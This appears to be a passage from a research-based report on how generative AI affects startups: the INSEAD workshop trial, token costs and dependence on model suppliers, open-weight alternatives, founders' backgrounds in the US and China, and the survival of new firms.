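Founders may also need to learn where in their business AI is useful. *Mapping AI into Production*, a March 2026 working paper by Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning, calls this the "mapping problem". Firms tend to apply AI to single tasks, such as drafting emails, but speeding up one task may hardly affect the whole business. In an example from Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI*, a job has ten steps of equal length, and doubling the speed of one step cuts the total time by only 5 per cent.

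The researchers worked with 515 young startups in an online accelerator run by the business school INSEAD. About half already had a product on the market, and about a third had revenue. According to Buteau's *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, every startup got about $25,000 in credits and AI tools, along with weekly three-hour technical classes. The only planned difference was in a separate series of workshops, where 255 randomly chosen startups studied how other firms had reorganised their work around AI and the other 260 studied standard topics such as identifying customers and testing ideas.

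One of the cases was FazeShift, which automates the collection of unpaid invoices. A clerk would normally copy data between a spreadsheet, accounting software and a bank's website, then write to the customer. FazeShift used AI for the whole sequence, not just the emails, and left people to deal with the exceptions.

The next table compares the results of startups that saw such cases with those of the others. Its last column shows how the researchers classified each outcome in the plan they registered in September 2025 (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*).

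| Outcome | Effect | Place in the registered plan |
|---|---|---|
| Uses found for AI | 8.8 instead of 6.1, or 44% more | Primary |
| Paying customers | 18% more likely (11 percentage points) | Part of a primary index |
| Tasks completed | 12% more | Secondary |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high | Secondary |
| Outside capital sought | 39.5% less | Secondary |
| Demand for staff | No change | Secondary |

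The additional tasks were internal, such as building products and financial models. Founders did not meet more customers or investors. According to Nielsen, the gains were not limited to founders with technical training, nor strongly concentrated among startups that were already ahead. This contrasts with the results in Kenya and suggests that good examples can partly make up for a lack of experience. But these founders had all won places in a selective programme. Both groups also had AI, so the experiment measures the value of knowing where to use it rather than of having it.

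### Missing firms, a few high earners and self-reported results

The reported dropout rate was only 1.6 per cent, but the researchers had 585 startups enrolled when they registered the plan, and 70 of them, or 12 per cent, are missing from the final sample. The blogger thinkingaides writes in *The Mapping Problem* that a startup had to file at least one weekly report after the start to be counted. The two groups ended up almost equal in size, which is reassuring, but the results could still be biased if, for example, struggling startups were more likely to leave one group than the other.

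The revenue result depends on a small number of firms, since the gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above, or about 25 of the 255 startups. In a hypothetical group of 100 startups, 90 earn $1,000 each and 10 earn $10,000 each, for a total of $190,000. If the workshops raise the revenue of the top 10 to $27,000 each and do nothing for the other 90, the total rises to $360,000, or 1.9 times as much.

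The true distribution is probably less extreme, since more of the startups gained customers. But thinkingaides reads one of the paper's charts as showing that 46.6 per cent of the treated startups had revenue, compared with 48.1 per cent of the others. If so, the workshops did not increase the share of startups with revenue, and the whole gain came from higher sales at those that had some. A founder in a similar programme therefore can't count on her revenue doubling.

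The data come from the founders' own weekly reports. Two people independently checked each reported use of AI and removed duplicates, and a third settled disagreements. Founders who had just spent an hour discussing uses of AI may still have been more likely to notice and report their own.

The drop in how much capital startups sought is harder to interpret. One of the workshop's cases, a software-testing firm called Ranger, showed how selling a service from the first day could delay the need for investors. Founders who studied it may have sought less money because the workshop presented this approach as good practice, even if their costs had not fallen. The amounts were also only what founders planned to raise, and such plans often change.

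Buteau notes that the experiment covered only ten weeks. Kim and colleagues' registered plan also included survival six months after the programme, which could not yet be measured when the paper appeared in March 2026. Survival was one of their three primary outcomes, so it will be an important check on the early gains.

### Later trials and people who have not yet started

The Kenyan owners used a model that is now more than three years old. A current system can examine a firm's accounts and request details about its customers before answering, which should make its advice less generic. The advice may still miss whatever the owner has left out, so newer models will not necessarily remove the gap between stronger and weaker performers.

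Several later trials should help show whether they do. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes an experiment in Kampala with a language model adapted to help entrepreneurs understand their customers and increase demand. In Tanzania, *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* compares groups that receive digital training, a Kiswahili voice assistant, both, or neither. If weaker performers do well with both but badly with the assistant alone, that would support the view that they lacked the knowledge to choose among its suggestions. *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs* (2025), a trial led from Chile, tests a short online course that teaches generative AI and basic business practices.

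All of these trials, like those in Kenya and at INSEAD, study people who already run a business or have begun to build one. *How Founder Expertise Shapes the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Cao and Bhatia, 2025) distinguishes between making an unviable idea viable and improving an existing venture. The completed trials provide evidence mainly on the second, so they are more informative about how firms perform than about whether new firms are founded.

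AI advice could also affect whether people start firms. About a fifth of the Kenyan owners' questions were about new business opportunities, including what to know before opening a photocopying shop. But the surveys measured revenue and profits, not whether the advice led anyone to open a second business or wisely give up the idea. INSEAD has since launched a ten-week programme for aspiring founders, who are closer to the decision to start a firm, but the participants will be people who were interested enough to apply.

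## New products built on other companies' models

Generative AI can help someone start almost any kind of firm by making drafting, coding and advice cheaper. It also makes new products possible, which Davidsson's framework calls generation. For example, Lilac Voice AI, one of the startups in Bena and colleagues' data, sells a voice system that takes customers' orders at drive-through restaurants. Few founders of such AI-native startups train their own model. Most pay another company each time their product uses one, so that company's prices and rules affect the startup from its first customer onwards.

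### From a rented model to a product

Suppose a founder builds a product that checks contracts for small construction firms. Her first version sends each contract to a supplier's model with a list of instructions, then shows the customer the reply. It reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues explain in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025) that suppliers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Tokens the model writes usually cost more than tokens it reads, and text that a program sends repeatedly costs less.

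A founder who trained her own leading model would spend many millions of dollars before she had a customer. Renting a model replaces this fixed cost with one that rises with use, much as cloud computing did for servers. But any programmer can rent the same model, so a rival could copy the first version of her product within days.

To make her product harder to copy, she might collect contracts that lawyers have corrected and have her program send the most relevant ones to the model along with each new contract. This improves the answers but raises the fees, because the model has more text to process. She might then connect the product to her customers' filing systems and approval procedures. Once a customer has two years of contracts in the product and staff who know how to use it, switching to another product becomes inconvenient. These additions bring back some fixed costs, mainly engineers'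 wages and lawyers' fees.

An ordinary software company spends almost nothing to serve one more user, but this founder pays to run the model on every contract. Suppose the average customer's contracts use 6 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens a month. At $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, close to the average prices Demirer and colleagues found for 2025, the model costs $9 a month per customer. Fixed costs are $15,000 a month.

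| Situation | Monthly price | Model fees | Other costs per customer | Margin per customer | Customers needed to cover fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $50 | $9 | $11 | $30 | 500 |
| Model fees halve | $50 | $4.50 | $11 | $34.50 | 435 |
| Fees halve, and rivals force the price down | $45.50 | $4.50 | $11 | $30 | 500 |
| Fees double | $50 | $18 | $11 | $21 | 715 |
| The fee per token halves, but a new version uses six times as many tokens | $50 | $27 | $11 | $12 | 1,250 |

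A fall in fees helps the founder only until her rivals, who pay the same fees, cut their prices. Heavy users can also cost the startup more than they pay. A customer who checks five times as many contracts as the average costs $45 a month in model fees, which leaves the startup with a $6 monthly loss. Ben Broca's one-person company had this problem with its Claude fees.

Whether fees are falling depends on which model a startup needs. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* estimates that quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the price of the cheapest class of models has halved about every 1.1 years, but flagship prices have not fallen steadily, because flagship models that reason at length before answering cost far more. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token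 stayed fairly stable as users moved to better models. The OECD also warns that the total cost of using AI may rise, because AI agents use many more tokens per task than chatbots do. A startup that sells agents could therefore see its margin shrink even as the price per token falls.

### How many startups sell AI

Bena and colleagues counted AI-enabled and AI-native startups by starting with about 260,000 startups in Crunchbase, about 44,000 of which had enough information to process.

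The study identified AI-enabled startups by having an AI agent search the web for pages that explicitly described a firm's internal use of AI. Selling an AI product did not count as evidence. The search found evidence for roughly 1,250 of the about 9,400 startups with enough of an online presence to assess, or 13 per cent. The true share is almost certainly higher, because most firms have little reason to publish the tools they use. OpenAI's products accounted for 49 per cent of the named tools and Anthropic's for 22 per cent, so internal users also rely heavily on a few suppliers, although a firm can replace a drafting tool more easily than the model inside its product.

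To identify AI-native startups, the researchers used a small OpenAI model to classify each firm from its profile and website. The model labelled 3,348 of the 21,510 startups it could classify, or 15.6 per cent, as AI-native. Among classifiable startups founded in 2023 or later, the share was 42.8 per cent. The table covers all 3,348, including those founded before 2023.

| What the AI-native startup offers | Startups | Share |
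|---|---|---|
| AI products for a particular industry or kind of work | 1,908 | 57.0% |
| Outside models combined with substantial data, workflow or software of its own | 639 | 19.1% |
| Tools for building or monitoring AI systems | 334 | 10.0% |
| Agents that carry out several steps with little help | 322 | 9.6% |
| Platforms that generate text, images or other content | 59 | 1.8% |
| Foundation models, AI infrastructure or data | 45 | 1.3% |
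| A simple interface to another company's model | 41 | 1.2% |

The OpenAI model also rated how much each AI-native product relied on outside AI services. It rated reliance as high for 43.8 per cent of products, medium for 51.0 per cent and low for 5.2 per cent. Simple interfaces are rare in the table, so many of the startups with high reliance must add something substantial of their own. The rating does not show whether a startup depends on one supplier or could use any of several.

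The 42.8 per cent figure is probably too high for startups in general, because only about 8 per cent of those in Crunchbase could be classified, and firms that sell AI probably have more informative websites than, say, new food brands. It certainly does not apply to all new businesses. Websites also seldom reveal which model a product uses, so the reliance ratings involve some guesswork. The method appendix includes no comparison with human judgements.

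The paper describes AI-native products as dependent on generative AI, but its appendix includes any startup with AI at the centre of its business, which could include an older image-recognition firm. Startups were classified in May 2026, so one founded in 2021 that later turned to AI would count as AI-native from its founding. This would make the rise after 2022 look smaller than it was.

Some founders of AI-native startups might otherwise have started ordinary software companies, so a high share of these startups does not show how many additional firms the new products led to. New products probably contributed to the increase in entry, because the AI-native share rose most in the categories most exposed to AI, but the data are not enough to separate their contribution from the effect of cheaper work.

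### OpenAI's platform from 2020 to 2025

A company that supplies the model for a startup's product can later make that startup unprofitable. Nzembayie and Urbano trace this pattern at OpenAI in *Generative AI platforms as institutional catalysts of digital entrepreneurship*, which covers June 2020, when OpenAI first sold access to GPT-3, to August 2025. They analysed 100 company announcements, online reactions to 32 events, and 24 organisations that had publicly said they used OpenAI's models.

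At first, access to other companies' models mostly helped startups. Copy.ai, which generates marketing text, started about four months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. It had early access to the model and soon raised millions of dollars. OpenAI later added security and compliance tools, which helped startups sell to large companies.

It also became harder for startups that adopted these tools to switch suppliers, because they wrote instructions and tests to suit one supplier's models and prepared compliance documents around its policies. The founder with the contract checker would face the same problem, since some of the work that protects her from rivals would also make it harder for her to switch.

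The 24 organisations differed in how much they depended on another company's model. Harvey built its legal product around GPT-4 and a custom version of OpenAI's technology. Notion added AI features to note and document software that people already used. If OpenAI had doubled its fees, Notion could have limited or dropped the features, but Harvey would have had to absorb the cost, raise its prices or rebuild its product.

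A supplier can affect its customers through its rules and product changes as well as its prices. OpenAI's usage policies determine which products startups may build with its models, and its rate limits cap the number of requests they can send. When OpenAI announced that it would retire its Assistants API, developers who had built on it had to plan a replacement. An upgrade can also hurt a startup, because a model that is better on average may be worse at the specific task the startup's product performs.

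Nzembayie and Urbano's main example is the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, when OpenAI removed older models from ChatGPT without warning. Users protested, OpenAI brought some of the models back, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the company had "totally screwed up". The episode is weaker evidence of harm to startups than the paper implies, because developers could still use most of the older models through the API. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 from the API a month earlier, which affected developers directly, but it had given them three months' notice.

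The paper also reports that online reactions turned from strongly positive in 2020 and 2021 to negative by mid-2025. Worries about dependence appeared in none of the early events but in 75 per cent of those in 2024. But the researchers chose discussions partly for their relevance to dependence, which would inflate these figures. They also had no internal data on what the changes cost any startup, so the study shows how dependence arises better than it measures the damage.

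### Suppliers that compete with their customers

Startups that sell coding tools have faced both a loss of access to AI models and competition from a supplier. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the direct access to its Claude models for one of them, Windsurf. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company received less than five days' notice. News reports at the time said OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf turned to other companies that host Claude and promoted Google's Gemini to its users. OpenAI's purchase fell through, and Anthropic restored access in July after another startup, Cognition, bought Windsurf.

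Anthropic also released its own coding product, Claude Code, in February 2025, while it was selling Claude to makers of similar tools, including Anysphere, the startup behind Cursor. Cursor still passed $1 billion in annualised revenue that November, and by then Anysphere had also introduced its own coding model. A startup can therefore survive competition from its supplier, at least in a market growing this fast.

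The supplier has a cost advantage. Suppose it spends $4 on the computing that it sells to the contract startup for $9. If its other costs were the same as the startup's, it would earn $30 per customer on an identical product priced at $45, while the startup would earn $25. But it would lose the $5 it now earns from each of the startup's customers, and other startups might hesitate to build on its models. The OECD also suggests that suppliers might keep their most capable models for selected partners, which would favour large companies.

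The American telephone network is an extreme example of such control. Stout and Fruits (2025), in *AI, Entrepreneurialism, and the Next Technological Ecosystem*, point out that until 1968, regulators barred customers from attaching other companies' devices to AT&T's network. Entrepreneurs therefore had no legal way to sell answering machines or early modems. However, AT&T was a monopoly, while AI startups can choose from several suppliers.

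### Switching suppliers and open-weight models

According to the OECD, the number of companies developing language models for reasoning, coding and similar work rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Over about three years, the number offering the best-performing model at some price point rose from two to eight. Marketplaces such as OpenRouter give developers access to hundreds of models through one API, so developers can switch models in minutes, though testing whether the product still works takes longer.

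Startups can also use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The developer cannot take back a downloaded copy, and many companies may host the same model and compete on price. Some models have more than 20 hosts. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) records that the Chinese company DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August 2026. Other hosts could still charge less for the models DeepSeek had already released.

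The best open-weight models are now a few months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated the gap by finding when a public closed model had first matched each open model's benchmark score. On 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap varies by field. Barry found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software, acknowledges that closed models also lead in expert office work and in finding details in very long documents, which could matter for a product that checks contracts.

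Open-weight models are generally much cheaper than closed models, but the saving is smaller for the most capable ones. Demirer and colleagues found that in December 2025 open-weight models cost almost 90 per cent less than closed models with the same benchmark scores. In September 2026, Mozilla put the best open model at 60 per cent of the price of the leading closed one. With a 90 per cent saving, the contract startup's model fees would fall from $9 to $0.90 per customer, and its margin would rise from $30 to $38.10. The startup could also run the model on a rented server. If the server cost $6,000 a month, the startup would need at least 667 customers for this to be cheaper than paying the original $9 fees, and someone would have to maintain the server.

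Many firms do switch models. Quartz (2026) reported that US companies using OpenRouter had sent more than 30 per cent of their tokens to Chinese models every week since early February, compared with 4.5 per cent in the first half of 2025. But OpenRouter probably attracts the developers most willing to change models. By mid-2025, about half of the firms in Demirer and colleagues' study used more than one model in a given month, but most of these sent over 90 per cent of their requests to a single model. The study's firm-level data came from Microsoft Azure, where only OpenAI's models were widely used, so even the firms that used several models may have had only one supplier.

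Price alone does not seem to persuade many users to switch models. *State of AI* (2026), another analysis of OpenRouter data, found that models that were 10 per cent cheaper had only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. This compares different models, so it does not show how customers would react if their own supplier raised its prices. According to Demirer and colleagues, Anthropic's new versions of Claude Sonnet took users mostly from older versions of Sonnet and took few from other companies.

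Switching costs explain some of this loyalty. The economist Frank Nagle told MIT Sloan that these costs can be significant and vary greatly between users, although he thinks other objections to open models rest on misconceptions. In Mozilla's survey of developers, half used both open and closed models, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. Developers who had given up on open models complained mainly about the work of running them. They complained about cost barely more than other developers did.

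A founder can prepare to switch models by writing a layer of software between the product and the model, and by regularly testing a second model on real customers' requests. This takes time when she has the least to spare. Switching works only if the second model is good enough, which is more likely for a product that sorts invoices than for a coding agent whose customers expect the best model available.

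## Who the additional founders are and where they start

Generative AI could help people who have never run a firm to start one, or mainly help those who already have useful skills. The evidence so far suggests that it makes earlier experience as a founder slightly less important, while technical experience still matters a great deal. Most of this evidence covers the years up to 2024, and very little of it concerns women, poor people or poor countries.

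### First-time founders in China

*AI as "Co-founder"* counts founders as experienced if they had founded another firm in the previous three years. Before ChatGPT's release, these experienced founders made up 27.5 per cent of all founders. Afterwards, their share fell by 0.4 percentage points in areas with AI patents, relative to other areas in the same city. It fell by 2.5 points among small firms and rose by 0.6 points among large ones.

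The paper concludes that first-time founders drove most of the increase in new firms. But nearly three-quarters of founders were first-timers anyway, so they would account for most of any increase. If an area goes from 100 new firms a quarter to 110 while experienced founders' share falls from 27.5 to 27.1 per cent, their number still rises from 27.5 to 29.8, which accounts for almost a quarter of the additional firms.

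The larger fall among small firms is less reliable, because China's new company law gave founders a reason to promise less capital, which can make a firm count as small instead of large. In a hypothetical case, 40 of 100 large firms and 16 of 100 small firms have experienced founders. If 20 of the large firms with first-time founders promise less capital and now count as small, the share with experienced founders falls from 16 to 13 per cent among small firms and rises from 40 to 50 per cent among large ones, while the overall share stays at 28 per cent. This reclassification therefore doesn't affect the overall fall, but that fall is small, at 0.4 points.

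### What local AI skills measure

The number of new firms hardly changed in Chinese areas with unusually many patents in fields other than AI, which suggests that AI skills matter more than general inventiveness. The same paper supports this with another comparison, in which areas with more than eight AI patents gained about 6.6 more firms per quarter than areas with one to eight. But areas with many AI patents may also be larger business districts, which would gain more firms from any nationwide growth.

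These results are about places, and the study has no data on individual founders' skills. It locates each patent at the address of the organisation that applied for it, such as a university or a company's head office. Most of the additional firms had little to do with developing AI, so a typical additional founder may have been a consultant or shopkeeper who learned about the tools from people nearby.

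Government support might also explain some of the pattern. In 2023, cities including Beijing, Hangzhou and Chengdu introduced subsidies for digital startups. Comparing areas within a city does not remove the effect of subsidies offered only in a technology park.

### Technical experience in the United States

Yan and Zhou (2026), in *AI and Returns to Experience in Entrepreneurship*, followed the careers of about 950,000 people, a 2 per cent sample of US LinkedIn users. They identified those who had worked in research, engineering or software development before ChatGPT's release, and compared people from industries that used AI heavily with people from other industries.

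Among people with technical experience, those from the heavy-use industries became more likely to found their first firm. The difference was 0.026 percentage points per quarter, an increase of about half over the comparison group's usual rate of 0.054 per cent. People without technical experience showed no significant change. Among technical people, the effect was largest for those with five to 14 years of work experience, and there was hardly any effect for those with less than five.

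This is surprising for a technology that anyone can use by typing a question. Yan and Zhou found a similar pattern after the deep-learning breakthrough of 2012, when using AI did require specialists. One possible reason is that an experienced engineer can judge whether AI-written code will work and knows which problems in the industry are worth solving.

The study's definition of a founder may exaggerate the role of technical people. It relies on job titles such as "founder", "owner" and "chief technology officer", and excludes only companies that were at least five years old when the person joined. An engineer who joins a two-year-old startup as chief technology officer therefore counts as a founder. The results were also much weaker, and mostly not significant, when the researchers ranked industries by what AI could do instead of by how much people used it.

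Bena and colleagues found a similar shift among the founders of startups listed in Crunchbase. After 2022, founders in industries more exposed to AI increasingly came from occupations that use it heavily. Their LinkedIn profiles mentioned AI and machine-learning skills more often, and raising capital and making deals less often. Some of the increase in AI skills may be relabeling, because a programmer who once wrote "data analysis" now has good reason to write "AI".

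In *Generative AI Expands Solo Entrepreneurial Entry, Yet Team Advantage Persists*, Kim and Kang studied more than 160,000 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present new products. Launches rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, especially among solo founders. This does not show that novices now find it easier to start, because a solo founder may be a highly experienced engineer.

The Chinese and American findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of experience. Someone who has never founded a firm may have spent ten years writing software. AI can explain to her how to register a company and set a price, which she would otherwise have learned by running a business.

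### Why entry spread out in one country and clustered in the other

In the United States, the additional firms appeared mainly outside the established venture capital hubs, which Bena and colleagues took to be California, Massachusetts and New York. Outside these hubs, the number of new firms grew by about 25 per cent more in exposed industries than in others, while there was no detectable difference within them. Like the study's overall estimate, the 25 per cent figure describes a typical industry, not the national total.

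In a comparison of counties, the number of new firms in an industry rose where that industry had employed an ordinary or small share of workers, and fell by about 14 per cent where it had employed an unusually large share. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Chinese result that areas with local AI skills gained most, because that result concerns AI skills rather than an industry's share of employment.

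| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Geographic units | States and counties | Cells of about 5 square kilometres |
| Groups compared | Industries more and less exposed to AI, inside and outside established centres | Cells with and without AI patents in the same city |
| Local feature measured | Venture capital, or employment in the new firm's industry | AI patents from 2010 to 2019 |
| Question | Did firms in exposed industries start in new parts of the country? | Which parts of a city gained the most firms? |

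Suppose AI leads to 20 additional firms in Columbus, Ohio, and none in San Francisco, and 15 of the 20 open near the university in Columbus, where AI researchers work. The American method would correctly show entry spreading beyond the hubs, and the Chinese method would correctly show it clustering around AI skills.

Some evidence fits this account. The Chinese effect remained when the researchers left out Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, partly because inland cities such as Chengdu, Xi'an and Wuhan also have many AI patents. *Gen Z doesn't think their degrees will land them work anymore* (Fore, 2026) reports data from the web-hosting company GoDaddy that show new business activity in some lesser-known US college towns, which are outside the usual hubs but may have many technically skilled people.

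The studies still partly conflict. If local skills mattered as much as they did in China, new software firms should not have become relatively rarer in counties that specialise in software, where software workers are common. Remote work may be part of the reason, since many people with computer-based jobs left expensive cities during the pandemic and could have founded firms where they settled. Researchers could test this by applying the Chinese study's method to neighbourhoods in American cities.

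The American figures may also overstate how widely new firms spread. One measure, the concentration of an industry's new firms across counties, fell by about 16 per cent more in exposed industries, but it can fall just because an industry has more new firms. An industry with one new firm scores 1, the maximum. If a second firm starts in another county, the score halves to 0.5, even if founders choose locations as before.

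### Opportunity and necessity

Researchers distinguish opportunity founders, who leave an acceptable job for something better, from necessity founders, who lack a good alternative. The difference matters for innovation because someone who needs an income next month will probably offer a familiar service rather than a product that takes two years to develop.

Bena and colleagues conclude that opportunity explains most of the entry they observed. The table shows how founders' backgrounds changed after 2022 in more exposed industries, relative to less exposed ones.

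| Founders' background | Average | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Last employer was among the fastest-growing tenth | 10.0% | +4.0 points |
| Last employer was among the fastest-shrinking tenth | 9.8% | +2.7 points, not significant |
| Held a managerial job | 70.6% | −4.1 points, weakly significant |
| Years of work experience | 15.0 | +0.5, not significant |
| Took a pay cut to start the firm | 20.9% | −2.5 points, not significant |

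The results for employers are less clear than the conclusion suggests. The estimates for growing and shrinking employers are close, and the estimate for shrinking employers is compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of almost 7 points. A growing company can also dismiss people, especially if it is replacing one kind of work with another.

The pay data are weaker still. They are statistical estimates based on details such as job title and location, so a founder who calls herself chief executive may be assigned a good salary even if she pays herself nothing. The result is also only a comparison between more and less exposed industries. After 2022, the share of founders who apparently took a pay cut rose by about 15 percentage points in less exposed industries and 13 points in more exposed ones. If these figures are roughly right, many more founders in both groups were giving up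 income, perhaps because they expected more from their firms or because they had fewer good jobs to choose from.

Evidence that people found firms out of necessity comes mainly from the technology sector. According to Bena and colleagues, *Generative AI and Entrepreneurial Entry*, a 2025 paper by Bao, Lou and Sun, suggests that generative AI may have pushed displaced tech workers into founding firms. The additional moves into self-employment that Marchesi and Tang found could also reflect necessity. Gupta and colleagues found longer unemployment and lower pay among displaced startup workers, which would give some of them a reason to found firms but does not show that they did.

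Founding may have increased among experienced engineers because AI made them more productive as founders. But technology companies also dismissed many engineers in 2022 and 2023, and some of them may have listed themselves as founders on LinkedIn while they looked for work. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by linking dismissal dates to company records and checking whether founding rose equally among people who kept their jobs.

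### Layoffs and young founders in 2026

Layoffs have continued since these studies' data ended. Garekar (2026), in *AI-linked layoffs in US spark new wave of one-person start-ups*, reports that more than 100 technology companies cut over 115,000 jobs in the first quarter of 2026. These layoffs are too few to explain the national surge in filings. If one in ten of these workers had applied for a US business tax number, they would have filed 11,500 applications, less than 1 per cent of the roughly 1.5 million filed that quarter. But the information sector received only about 11,000 applications a month, so 11,500 applications could have made a large difference there.

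Many of the other new filers seem to be adding a second income. Wink (2026), in *As more Americans start businesses, fewer are building companies*, reports that solo filings have doubled since 2019, while the number of full-time business owners has stayed flat. If most of the additional applicants had lost their jobs and were living off their new businesses, the number of full-time owners should have risen.

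Weak graduate hiring may be pushing some young people to start firms. Jones's *Youth start-ups hit record as graduate vacancies fall 43 per cent* (2026) reports that 19.6 per cent of people aged 18 to 24 in Britain were running a new business, while graduate vacancies had fallen by 43 per cent. That share probably includes many side businesses. IANS's *Unemployed Chinese youth launching solo AI startups in a brutal market* (2026) describes jobless young people in China starting AI companies alone. Such reports show that some people start firms because they lack job options, but not how many do.

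AI may contribute to both motives. Hindustan Times' *20-Somethings Are Ditching Entry-Level Jobs to Become Their Own Bosses* (2026) says AI is unsettling young people's job prospects while making it easier for them to start businesses. Other founders start with a specific idea. CBS News' *Entrepreneurship is booming in the U.S. Gen Zers are leading the way* profiles Melanie Herbert, who spent years in hospital treatment and founded a health technology company for older Americans while a student.

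Young founders remain a minority in the United States. The Bank of America Institute counted more than four founders from Generation X, now in their late forties and fifties, for every one from Generation Z in the year to June 2026. In 2020, when most of Generation Z was still very young, the ratio was 26 to one. Gusto, a payroll company that sells services to small firms, surveyed 1,051 people who started businesses in 2025. Generation Z accounted for 9 per cent of them and baby boomers for 5 per cent, according to Georgia CEO's *Gen Z Entrepreneurs Outnumber Baby Boomers in New Business Starts* (2026).

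### Gender, education, income and poorer countries

Men made up 78 per cent of the founders in Bena and colleagues' data, and their share did not change significantly in exposed industries. The estimate is imprecise, and women's share could have risen by up to 5 percentage points or fallen by about 2. The researchers infer that lack of money is not the only reason so few founders are women. The small number of women in engineering could be another reason if founders need technical experience to benefit from AI, but the researchers did not test this.

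The change in founders' education is clearer. On a six-point scale from high school to doctorate, the average education level of founders in exposed industries fell by 0.18 points relative to other founders, equivalent to 18 in every 100 having one level less. Their work experience did not fall, so AI may have made a graduate degree less useful than practical technical skills. However, the founder data cover only about a third of the startups in Crunchbase and leave out most ordinary small businesses.

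None of the studies of firm entry has measured the wealth of founders' families. The Bank of America Institute found that a growing share of young founders came from lower-income households, but the bank's customers may not be typical, and many students have low incomes only temporarily. A study that linked company registrations to the tax records of founders' parents, as Bell and colleagues did for inventors, could show whether AI is bringing people from poorer families into entrepreneurship.

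The main estimates of how AI affects the founding of firms cover only the United States and China. The best evidence from poorer countries is about people who already own businesses, such as the Kenyan shopkeepers and farmers whose gains from AI advice were unequal. In countries where few people have formal technical jobs, AI advice might help more because human experts are scarce, or less because few people can check it. Company registrations would miss much of the effect, since many of the smallest businesses there never register.

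## Survival, quality and growth of the new firms

Most firms founded with the help of generative AI are still too young for anyone to know how they will turn out, but official data show the usual survival rates for new businesses. Of the US private-sector establishments that opened in March 2013, 79.6 per cent were still open a year later and 34.7 per cent after ten years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2018) reports the same one-year rate for 569,419 establishments. Of firms founded in March 2019, 51.6 per cent were operating five years later (Sherwood News, 2025).

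Survival is lower in the information sector, which includes software publishers. According to *Small Business Failure Rates in 2024* (Van Dyke, 2025), about 75 per cent of new businesses in the sector last a year, and 29 per cent of those started in 2013 lasted ten. If AI draws founders towards software, the average survival rate of new firms could fall even if firms in each industry last as long as before.

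### Why firms founded since 2022 are hard to judge

A firm that opened in January 2023 will not be five years old until 2028, and one built with the coding agents of 2025 is at most in its second year. Official figures are also published late. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026) reported job gains and losses for the last quarter of 2025 on 29 July 2026. Data on the age of businesses take even longer. In late May 2026, *The Age of Oregon's Private Business Establishments* (Grimoldby, 2026) was using figures from March 2025.

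These data count a business's age from the first quarter in which it has employees. Someone who runs a software firm alone for three years and then hires an assistant will appear as a new employer in the fourth year, while similar founders who gave up before hiring will never appear. If AI leads founders to hire later, official survival rates could rise just because more weak firms close before entering the data.

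Survival is also a weaker sign of success when a firm costs little to keep open. An owner who pays $100 a month for software can take another job and leave the website running for years, whereas one who needs $10,000 a month for wages must find customers or close.

The number of employees has become a less reliable sign of growth. Among users of the payroll company Gusto, firms founded in 2024 in industries that use AI had about 6 per cent fewer employees after 12 months than those founded in 2023, according to *Leaner Startups, More Founders* (Bowen, 2026). The 2024 firms may have been growing more slowly, or needed fewer people for the same sales.

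### More weak firms and more strong ones

In theory, generative AI could lower the average quality of new firms by making entry cheaper, so that people try weaker ideas, or raise it by improving each attempt with better tools. Both effects can occur at once.

| | Firms | Chance of a large success | Large successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| With AI: founders who would have started anyway | 1,000 | 6% | 60 |
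| With AI: additional founders | 500 | 2% | 10 |
| With AI: all founders | 1,500 | 4.7% | 70 |

The success rate falls, but the original founders do better and the number of large successes rises by 40 per cent. Similarly, after cloud computing arrived, more venture-backed startups failed, but the successful ones were more valuable.

In the discussion of *AI as "Co-founder"*, Hui Chen asked whether AI was replacing ambitious startups in China with marginal ones. Chen assumed that small firms register 0.5 million yuan of capital and large ones 2 million, and estimated that the shift towards small firms had cut newly registered capital by about 1.2 trillion yuan a year, compared with private investment of about 25 trillion in 2024. But the calculation uses the whole national shift, not just the part that AI caused. Registered capital is also only the amount that owners promise to put in, and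 the new company law made that promise more expensive to keep. The estimate is therefore weak evidence that founders have become less ambitious.

### Solo launches and top rankings on Product Hunt

Kim, Kang and Jaeyong Song provide more direct evidence in *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*. They treat each new product on the website Product Hunt as an entry, whether or not it belongs to a company. Their data cover 160,143 launches, mostly between April 2020 and July 2025. Launches rose by 40 per cent, from 29,326 in 2022 to 41,169 in 2023, and continued to grow.

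Solo launches grew faster than team launches. Compared with 2022, the difference was about 10 per cent in 2023, 23 per cent in 2024 and 86 per cent in 2025. Most of the shift came well after ChatGPT's release, when AI could do much more of the programming. Because teams could use the same tools, these estimates measure how the mix of founders changed, not how many launches AI caused.

The share of firms with a solo founder rose most in categories where teams had been common, such as financial technology and subscription software. This suggests that AI took over some of a co-founder's work, although the share had less room to rise in categories where most founders already worked alone.

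Teams nevertheless kept their lead in the site's daily rankings.

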